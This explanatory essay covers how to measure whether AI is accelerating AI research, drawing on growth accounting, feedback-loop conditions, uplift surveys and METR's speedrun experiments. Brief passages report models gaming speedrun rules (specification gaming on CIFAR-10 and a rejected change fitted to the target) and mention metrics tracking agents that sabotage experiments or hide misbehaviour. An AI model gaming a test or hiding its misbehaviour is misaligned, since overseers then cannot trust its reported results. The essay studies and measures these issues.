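Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a case of AI improving AI that is small enough to trace from start to finish. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Google's Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the system builds new programs from the best ones. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made one kernel, a step in Gemini's code, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so Gemini models helped speed up the training of their successors.

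The discovery enters the accounts three times. The compute that AlphaEvolve used in its search is AI labour, so it belongs in research effort, where it replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments. The shorter training run then raises algorithmic efficiency. Finally, Google can use the savings, or extra revenue from a better model, to buy more chips, which will count as growth in compute in later accounts.

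The classification of the second entry depends on the unit of measurement. The new kernel does the same multiplication with about the same number of operations, so it raises efficiency only if the researcher measures training time. If the researcher counts FLOP, the gain is higher chip utilisation and belongs with compute. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and a simpler circuit for a future chip. Neither would appear in an estimate of A, although AI labour produced both.

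### Weighting an improvement by its cost

In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that if an economy is efficient and one industry's productivity gain is small, total productivity rises by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Industries' sales shares can add up to more than 1, because a more productive steel industry also makes cars cheaper.

For a training run, the corresponding weight is the component's share of the running time. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). The whole run became 1% shorter, so the kernel took about 5% of the original training time. Large speedups of small components are therefore weak evidence of fast progress. To triple its efficiency in a year, a laboratory would need about 110 separate savings of 1%.

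The weight also shrinks as the component improves. Making this kernel infinitely fast would save only the 5% of training time that it used to take. Cunningham and colleagues describe the general case with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI agents improve only A₂, the second process takes a shrinking share of the cost, and further improvements to it hardly affect A. Some components also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. An acceleration that depends on such components will stall unless AI agents also learn to improve the others.

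### Leaving out AI labour

The laboratory in the earlier research-effort example doubled its researchers, increased its experimental compute 3.3-fold and used ten times as much AI inference. Suppose its algorithmic efficiency tripled that year, and treat growth as steady. The estimated return to research then depends on which inputs the accountant includes:

| Inputs counted | Growth of research effort | Return to research |
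|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2.0× | 1.6 |
| Researchers and experimental compute | 2.7× | 1.1 |
| The same plus AI inference | 3.4× | 0.9 |
| The same, with inference adjusted for better models | 4.9–7.1× | 0.6–0.7 |

Leaving out AI inference raises the return from 0.9 to 1.1 because it credits the agents' discoveries to the people who worked with them. A forecaster who uses 1.1 and then adds a growing population of AI researchers will count the agents' contribution twice.

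The last row is a quality adjustment of the kind Jorgenson and Griliches made for educated workers. An hour of inference on this year's model does more research than an hour on last year's. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is worth 15–30% more inference compute. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, each unit of inference becomes 8 to 67 times as useful after a year. They warn that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

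The choice of inputs matters in the debate about self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would give a return above 1. It measures effort by the number of human researchers, as in the first row. For the years before coding agents, leaving out AI labour makes little difference, but leaving out experimental compute could make a large difference.

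### Compute that better algorithms pay for

A problem remains even when every input is counted correctly, because higher productivity can itself cause inputs to grow. Hulten pointed out in 1979 that better technology raises people's incomes, and they use some of that income to buy more capital. Correcting for this nearly doubled technology's estimated share of American growth for 1948–66.

The same correction could be large in AI. Suppose training compute grows 5× in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, so efficiency accounts for 41% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. Now suppose the company funded half of the logarithmic growth in training compute with money it got because of its better algorithms. Without those algorithms, it would have lost that half too, so efficiency was responsible for 70% of the growth in effective compute.

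No company has published the data needed to replace the invented half with a real figure. Investors pay for most of the chips, and they are betting on future models as much as current ones. Researchers also need chips to find better algorithms, so a similar correction would raise compute's share. The two corrected shares could easily add up to more than 100%. Researchers have to trace the effects through the whole feedback loop to find out whether the process can continue without outside help.

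### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three terms. It is easiest to see in the model of research used earlier, where efficiency grows at the rate

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Now let research effort R rise with capability, and let capability rise with efficiency, while human labour and chips stay fixed:

ln R = constant + u × C

C = constant + k × ln A

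- C is capability in ECI points.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point.
- k is the number of points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by 1.

Substituting the second equation into the first, and the result into the growth rate, gives

g_A = constant × A^(λuk − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the exponent is positive, which means λuk is greater than β. Dividing by β gives

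(λ / β) × u × k > 1

The first term is the return to research, the second is the response of effort to capability, and the third is the response of capability to efficiency. The product doesn't depend on the units of the index. If Epoch AI doubled every ECI score, k would double and u would halve.

If the product is below 1, it also determines how quickly the loop fades. With β equal to 1 and no feedback, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. If the product is 0.56, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so doublings might take 12, 16 and 22 months. A feedback loop can therefore bring much more progress than no loop, even if it can't sustain itself.

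### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. They also assume that efficiency and compute affect capability equally, so they set k at 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute. The condition then requires u to be above 1/6.5, meaning that research effort must rise by more than about 15% for each additional ECI point.

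A year of algorithmic progress triples efficiency, which adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. The loop reaches the threshold and sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort with no new staff or chips, because tripling effort kept efficiency growing at that rate in the past.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by 15%. Nobody has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a reported 4-fold gain in output among Anthropic's staff. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Spreading the 4-fold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point, below the required 15%.

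Both figures are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues did not publish the following variations, but they come from putting other estimates into the same formula. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses for the whole training process, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. If it grows 1.5-fold, about the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, the return is 0.37 and the threshold rises to 42%. An uplift of 1.4- to 2-fold, the range in a METR survey, implies only 2–4% a point. The last three columns of the table give the product of the three terms:

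| Uplift over 16 points | Gain in effort per point | Efficiency grows 1.5× a year (threshold 42%) | 3× a year (threshold 15%) | 10× a year (threshold 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination is above 1, and it is hard to reconcile with the index. With k at 6.5, a 10-fold gain in efficiency adds 15 points. The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year in total, and some of that came from more training compute. If 10× is right for the frontier, k is probably lower than 6.5, which would raise the threshold again.

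The 9% is also too high because it reflects how much more staff said they produced, and their work is only part of research effort. If researchers account for a third of research costs and compute for the rest, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The 9% per point then falls to 3%, which lowers the product from 0.56 to 0.19.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had raised output only 1.3-fold after the first 8 points and 4-fold after all 16. Each of the last 8 points would then have added 14%, close to the threshold, before any correction for the researchers' share. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. I think the calibration is fair evidence that the loop was too weak on average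 between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence about the newest models.

### How much AI speeds up research

The best experimental evidence is from early 2025, which is old for this field. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on the tasks of 16 experienced software developers. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought the tools had saved them time, and overestimated the saving by about 40 percentage points.

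METR repeated the trial later that year. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers the central estimate a bad proxy for the true effect, because the developers and tasks for which AI would help most tended to drop out. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long each task took.

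Randomised trials may become harder to run as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. Surveys avoid that difficulty, but they rely on people guessing what they would have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question.

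Gains in speed and value differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and in the other 10 she builds charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 without it. She now does in 40 hours what would once have taken 130, a 3.3-fold speedup. If the charts and dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of analysis, the value of her work has risen 1.5-fold. This is the index-number problem again, because the measured gain depends on which set of tasks is used as weights.

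Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists this among work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting it as four years of research effort would greatly overstate its value.

Even METR's figures for value may be too high. Its staff, who know how badly developers misjudged the effect in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave answers of 10-fold or more to at least two questions about value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. Respondents put their gain at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold a year later, an increase of less than 3%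 for each of the 16 points.

The 4-fold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should reduce the problem with new tasks. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, and the poll concerned a different model from the one whose ECI score Cunningham and colleagues used. But the respondents had a better model than most of METR's respondents did, and perhaps more compute to run it on, so their true gain could well be above 2-fold.

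Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. To test research judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next and asked its models what they would have done. Another model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the test can measure improvement between models but not whether a model has better judgment than its users.

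Spending on AI labour gives a separate check. If AI agents enter research effort as inference compute multiplied by a quality term, Cunningham and colleagues show that the response of effort to capability is

u = γ × S_K

where S_K is inference's share of research spending and γ is the value of one more ECI point relative to more inference, the 0.15–0.3 used above. To reach 15%, inference would have to take at least half of all research spending even with the higher γ, and more than all of it with the lower one.

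Suppose OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding inference was from 0.2% to 20%. If compute made up 70% of research spending, S_K would be 14% and u would be 2–4%. This matches the range from METR's survey, but the 20% is invented. The method could also understate the current effect, because a company that increases one use of compute 100-fold in six months has probably not finished adjusting. The last dollar it spends on agents may still produce more research than the last dollar it spends on anything else.

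### Why the ratio fails once acceleration begins

The calibration estimates the return to research from the ratio g_A / g_R, which is temporarily too low after the growth of effort speeds up. If the true return is 1 and the growth of effort jumps from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, the ratio immediately drops to 0.48. A year later it has recovered to 0.90 if β is 1, but only to 0.59 if β is 0.2. Nobody knows β well enough to say how much to correct for this delay.

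A worse problem appears if AI supplies all the growth in effort. With staff and chips fixed, effort grows only because capability does, and capability grows only because efficiency does:

g_R = u × k × g_A

The ratio g_A / g_R then equals 1 / (u × k). A researcher who uses this ratio as the return to research and multiplies it by u and k will always get 1, whether the acceleration is exploding or dying out. The researcher has to estimate the return from an experiment or from data from before the loop closed. Using the older data requires assuming that the return hasn't changed since.

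That assumption may fail when the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard models wrongly allow unlimited effort to produce unlimited progress at any moment. His example is a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, often in sequence.

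AI research has the same limits. Each step of a training run depends on the previous one, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible "parallelization technology", and assumes that useful effort is limited by the number of researchers or the quality of these tools, whichever is the tighter constraint.

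If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition still applies. If they improve faster than the technology itself but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and the acceleration stops.

In Trammell's model, a historical return below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a return above 1 no longer guarantees one. AI agents have advantages over human teams because they can share code and experiment logs instantly, and new copies need no training. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He also notes that copies of one model tend to share biases, so they may explore fewer ideas than an equally large group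 of people.

### Loops through revenue and other industries

The three-term condition holds chips fixed, although AI companies use revenue and investment to buy more. With L for the product of the three terms, r for the return to research, s for compute's share of research spending and e for the percentage increase in a company's budget from 1% more effective compute, the longer condition of Cunningham and colleagues becomes, if data is left out,

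L + e + (e × r × s) > 1

The second term is the loop through training compute, and the third is the loop through compute for research. If L is 0.56, r is 1, s is 65% and e is 0.3 (an invented value), the sum is 0.56 + 0.30 + 0.20, or 1.06. In this case, two loops that would each fade on their own sustain an acceleration together, though it would be slower than one through software alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) extends this reasoning to an "innovation network", in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips speed up software research. Growth becomes explosive if these links and the extra research funding from higher output together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress,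 full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years.

The two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong one loop has been so far, while Davidson and colleagues ask what would follow if AI did all software research. The surveys and trials describe people who still do much of that work themselves, so they provide little evidence about full automation. The network result does show why a weak software loop alone doesn't rule out acceleration.

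### What developers test for

Several developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to extra precautions when models become dangerous enough, cover AI's ability to do AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) compares the versions in force in March 2026. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

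Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, is the easiest to express in growth-accounting terms. If compute normally grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 225-fold in two years. To match that in one year with the usual growth in compute, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold, which is 3.5 times its normal rate on a logarithmic scale. Research effort would have to be 3.5 times its normal level if doubling effort doubles the rate of progress, and about 12 times if doubling the rate takes four times the effort. By comparison, a 4-fold gain for researchers alone raises effort only about 1.6-fold when they make up a third of the cost.

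This threshold measures the speed of progress, not whether the acceleration can sustain itself. A company could double its rate of progress with AI agents and then lose the gain, or it could have a self-sustaining loop that starts slowly and doesn't cross the threshold for some time. OpenAI's threshold should give an earlier warning because it concerns the usefulness of AI labour, but it doesn't require any measured change in algorithmic efficiency.

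System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly contain benchmark results and staff opinions. Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff took part in a survey on whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely replace a junior researcher. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent cards show that models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. These tests cover parts of research that are easy to score. An AI system could do extremely well on them and still raise research effort very little if choosing and interpreting experiments limits progress.

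Outsiders check some of this work. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. Anthropic has also begun publishing figures on productivity, AI's role in development and the resources it uses. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the company has not set thresholds for these metrics that would trigger limits, and that none of the metrics measures whether staff still understand the research.

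Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies to track. Several correspond directly to terms in the condition:

| Quantity needed | Proposed metric | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Better data and larger training runs can also cause the fall |
| Growth of research effort | Number and seniority of researchers, and compute by use | Companies classify work differently |
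| Weights on people and compute | Compute's share of research spending | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| Response of effort to capability | Staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time | People misjudge their own gains |

The second and third rows need little new work because companies already keep payroll and computing records. But those records are commercially sensitive, because they could show a rival how much compute a company has and what it is working on. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the compute and spending figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. For surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of the people whose work is being judged.

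The remaining metrics mainly concern safety and oversight. Companies would compare AI's effect on safety research with its effect on capabilities research, list what AI agents may do without human approval, and record attempts by agents to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. They would also track defects in AI-generated work and how long people took to find them. These figures also matter for the accounts, because an agent that quickly produces faulty experiments adds less to research effort than its compute bill suggests.

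Most of the 14 metrics describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over nearly every research task while progress still depended on one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. Headcount might grow, because the remaining human work would become more valuable. If AI then learned to do that last activity, progress could speed up sharply while the metrics hardly changed.

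## Tests that hold the inputs fixed

Most estimates of algorithmic progress require subtracting the effect of inputs that grew at the same time. Some public competitions avoid this by fixing the hardware, the data and the target, and letting contestants compete to reach the target faster. A new record must then come from better methods, so nobody has to fit a scaling law or choose weights for the inputs.

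The best-known example in AI is the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until its error on a set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. In an April note, METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The gain since the original GPT-2 in 2019 is about 700-fold.

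Part of this gain comes from better use of the chips. According to METR's note, the number of operations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to 27- to 41-fold over seven years. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half of the 700-fold gain. Lower-precision numbers and faster code for the chips, such as FlashAttention, account for much of the rest.

### Seven records

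In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected seven series of this kind to see whether AI had sped up the discovery of better algorithms. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible.

| Series | Held constant | Progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Chips, text and target error | About 700-fold faster, 2019–2026 | Five records |
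| CIFAR-10 | One A100 chip, 94% accuracy at recognising small images | Latest record cut 2.59 seconds by about 23% | The latest acknowledged record |
| Stockfish | Machine, time limit and opponent | About 675 Elo points, 2013–2026 | One 0.6% speed improvement |
| Gurobi | Machine and set of problems | 1.4-fold faster over four yearly releases | None |
| MIPLIB | A public library of problems | Hundreds of better solutions over 28 releases | None stated |
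| Hutter Prize | 1 GB of Wikipedia text, one processor | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Matrix multiplication | The mathematical problem | Exponent down from 2.8074 (1969) to 2.3713 (2024) | None |

A tester runs 20,000 games between each new build of Stockfish and the same old version. The program has gained about 50 Elo points a year, and a 50-point lead means an expected score of 57%. Gurobi is a commercial solver for problems such as scheduling, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Its last four releases were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than their predecessors. The largest waves of improvement on MIPLIB, a collection of similar problems, came in 2019 and 2020. The last row concerns the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024.

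METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven. But the sharp rise in reports of security flaws shows that AI can have an obvious effect on a public data series. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. OpenSSL, an encryption library, went from 6 to 39 by early August.

Several of the optimisation series couldn't have shown an acceleration yet. Gurobi's latest release in the data dates from 2025, before the January 2026 breakpoint. Records for text compression and the matrix exponent arrive years apart, so a few months without a new record is little evidence either way. In the nanoGPT series, progress almost stopped between January and August 2025 and then became regular, and METR thinks contestants may have used AI without saying so. The collection is good evidence against a dramatic acceleration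 in public optimisation work before August 2026, but weak evidence against a modest one.

### Why public records might miss an acceleration

METR calls the result somewhat of a puzzle. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. One possible explanation is a difference in spending. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody is known to have spent that much on chess engines. Language models may also be less suited to optimisation than to looking for bugs, and patchy data would hide some of any acceleration.

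AI companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret. OpenAI has announced that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made token generation more than 15% more efficient, but none of the seven series includes this improvement. Companies also restrict what outsiders can do. Anthropic limited how useful Fable 5 was for developing frontier models, and at first it didn't tell users when the limits applied.

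METR later saw some of the private evidence, and reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports the idea that useful methods remain unpublished, but it doesn't show that the company is discovering them faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

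Newer models are also much better at these tasks. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5 also worked for longer (8.7 days, compared with 3.0 for Opus 4.8 and 1.1 for GPT-5.5), so the models' ability isn't the only difference.

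In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a budget-limited nanoGPT speedrun. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on METR's tests of public models. If the stronger models are widely used for optimisation, the trend in the public series could change after the period that Cunningham and Rush examined.

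### What a record leaves out

A record shows that a method improved but not how much research the improvement took, so nobody can calculate research productivity from these series alone. They leave out failed attempts and the work behind borrowed ideas. METR's April note attributes a factor of 6.7 of the speedrun's 31-fold gain to techniques imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to adaptations and 1.6 to ideas invented in the competition.

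Small competitions also miss methods that help only in large training runs, and they reward tricks that work only in small ones. Some discoveries do transfer to large runs. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, cut the speedrun's time by 21% in 2024, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

The target can also distort the work. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains on CIFAR-10 by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9.0 and 9.75. Stopping as soon as a model reaches 94% saves time in this contest, but it may not help train a different model. A later claim of 1.828 seconds, by a team using Fable, would beat the acknowledged record by about 8%. The organisers haven't acknowledged it, and METR notes concerns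 that the method exploits the wording of the rules.

### The expenditure horizon

A July note from METR (2026) adds the missing measure of effort by plotting improvement against money spent. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people below that budget and worse above it.

To estimate the human curve for nanoGPT, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500.

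METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from record 78, set in March 2026. Each could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran the winning solutions at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs. Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5%, which gave it a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300. METR values all human work on the speedrun over two years at about $250,000.

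The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by timing the steps of its own runs. He rejected its method of freezing part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target, because the method was too closely fitted to that number.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

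| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The $2,500 is probably too low, because METR left out the 500 hours that one contributor estimated he had also spent thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that time adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the contributors reported for an average record.

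The agents' costs may be too high, because experiments made up 70–90% of their spending and METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful ones. The human figure excludes computing, on which the two contributors had spent only $3,000–4,000 each. But METR expects that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' gains had largely levelled off.

The human data also bear on self-sustaining acceleration. The labour needed for a 1% speedup stayed about the same while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. In the research model used earlier, this implies a β close to zero, meaning that improvements were barely getting harder to find. The return to research, λ/β, would then be very large. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range. The evidence is weak even for this range, because the language model's estimates of effort agreed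 poorly with the contributors' own.

### Picking the low apples

If an agent beats people on a $1,000 budget, why not run it a hundred times? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot in an orchard that picks quickly but can't reach the high branches. Running it again doesn't make it taller. They write the share of improvements still undiscovered as

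remaining = h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

- h is the share of improvements within the agent's reach.
- x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar.

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With r_H set at 1 per million dollars, equal budgets give:

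| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $179,000 | 33% | 16% |
| $500,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $1 million | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is just above $500,000, but a laboratory should stop paying for agents at $179,000, when they find no more improvements per additional dollar than people do. By then, the agents have found a third of the improvements. Finding the same third with people would have cost $405,000, so the agents save $226,000. This is a one-time saving, and human researchers then find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as before.

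In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in efficiency that soon levels off, whereas in the usual models of AI research, a better AI model raises research effort and keeps progress faster for as long as people use it. Frequent releases could make the jumps look like a smooth trend. In the apple-picking model, algorithmic efficiency also doesn't fully describe the state of research, because two laboratories with equally good methods have different prospects if one has already had its agents make the easy improvements.

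An agent's measured ability therefore depends on where it starts. Record 78 already included an improvement credited to AI, so METR's agents probably had less left to find than if they had started from purely human work.

Other evidence fits the model fairly well. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve a small training program for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%. Karpathy said the changes were real but not groundbreaking. In METR's runs, though, the newer models kept gaining from each doubling of spending into the thousands of dollars, so their gains levelled off more slowly than the equation predicts.

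Cunningham and Shetty's model covers only agents working alone. It leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers, the chips needed for experiments, and the new improvements that become easy to find after people make a discovery. In a version where agents improve their successors, progress sustains itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon yields enough discoveries to more than double the next generation's time horizon. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for current agents, which nobody has measured.

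### Retraining old recipes at several scales

A company could measure its efficiency gains, and how much they depend on scale (γ), by training models with its complete 2024 and 2026 methods at several levels of compute. Using each method with each year's data in turn would also separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better data.

Small versions of these tests are cheap. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a $998 run that trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65 billion tokens, using about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that price per FLOP, training every combination of two methods and two datasets at four scales, each ten times the last and the largest matching this run, would cost about $4,400. Each method also needs its settings tuned at each scale, and ten attempts per model would raise the total to about $44,000. One run of each combination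 at 10²³ FLOP would add roughly $265,000. At the scale of Grok 4, each run would cost about $330 million, so results at that scale will probably still have to be extrapolated from smaller runs.

Gundlach and colleagues used this design at small scale to compare LSTMs with Transformers. Vergnes's run was about 7,500 times as large as their largest, so one person's budget could extend the comparison to much larger runs. Only the companies can make the comparison for their own recent methods.

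### Assigning compute and staff at random

A company could measure how much another chip or researcher adds to research by randomly assigning teams to receive extra compute, extra staff, both or neither. The first two groups would show the elasticity of discovery with respect to each input. The group with both would show whether the inputs substitute for each other, which couldn't be determined from company spending data.

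The main drawback is that other teams get less work done while they have fewer chips, and this loss could be large. Suppose teams' output typically varies by a factor of 2.7 for reasons unrelated to the experiment, and the elasticity of output with respect to compute is 0.5. A company would need about 760 teams to reliably detect the effect of 50% more compute, but 65 would be enough to detect the effect of four times the compute. Comparing each team with itself over several periods would reduce these numbers, but teams share discoveries, which makes any comparison between them less clear.

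No company appears to have published such a trial. It would be easier to start by randomising the budgets of AI agents, since a researcher can begin many runs from the same point. Forty runs at METR's maximum of $10,000 would cost $400,000 and could show how far extra agent labour makes up for fewer experiments. So far, METR has only observed informally that access to more chips let agents spend their inference budget about twice as fast and made their experiments slightly more ambitious. The result would apply to agents on one small task, so it couldn't replace an experiment with human teams.

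### Staggering access to a stronger model

When a company finishes a new model, it could give half of its research teams access a few weeks before the rest, again choosing them by lot. Comparing the two groups would help estimate u, the increase in research effort from one more point of capability. This is the least certain term in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that kept developers and tasks out of earlier uplift studies. The company would lose only what the new model would have added to the other teams' work during those weeks.

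Outsiders can run a smaller version. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI, and estimates the cost at around $10,000 per new model, or up to ten times that with experts in fields such as AI research. After struggling to recruit participants, METR also planned shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

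METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

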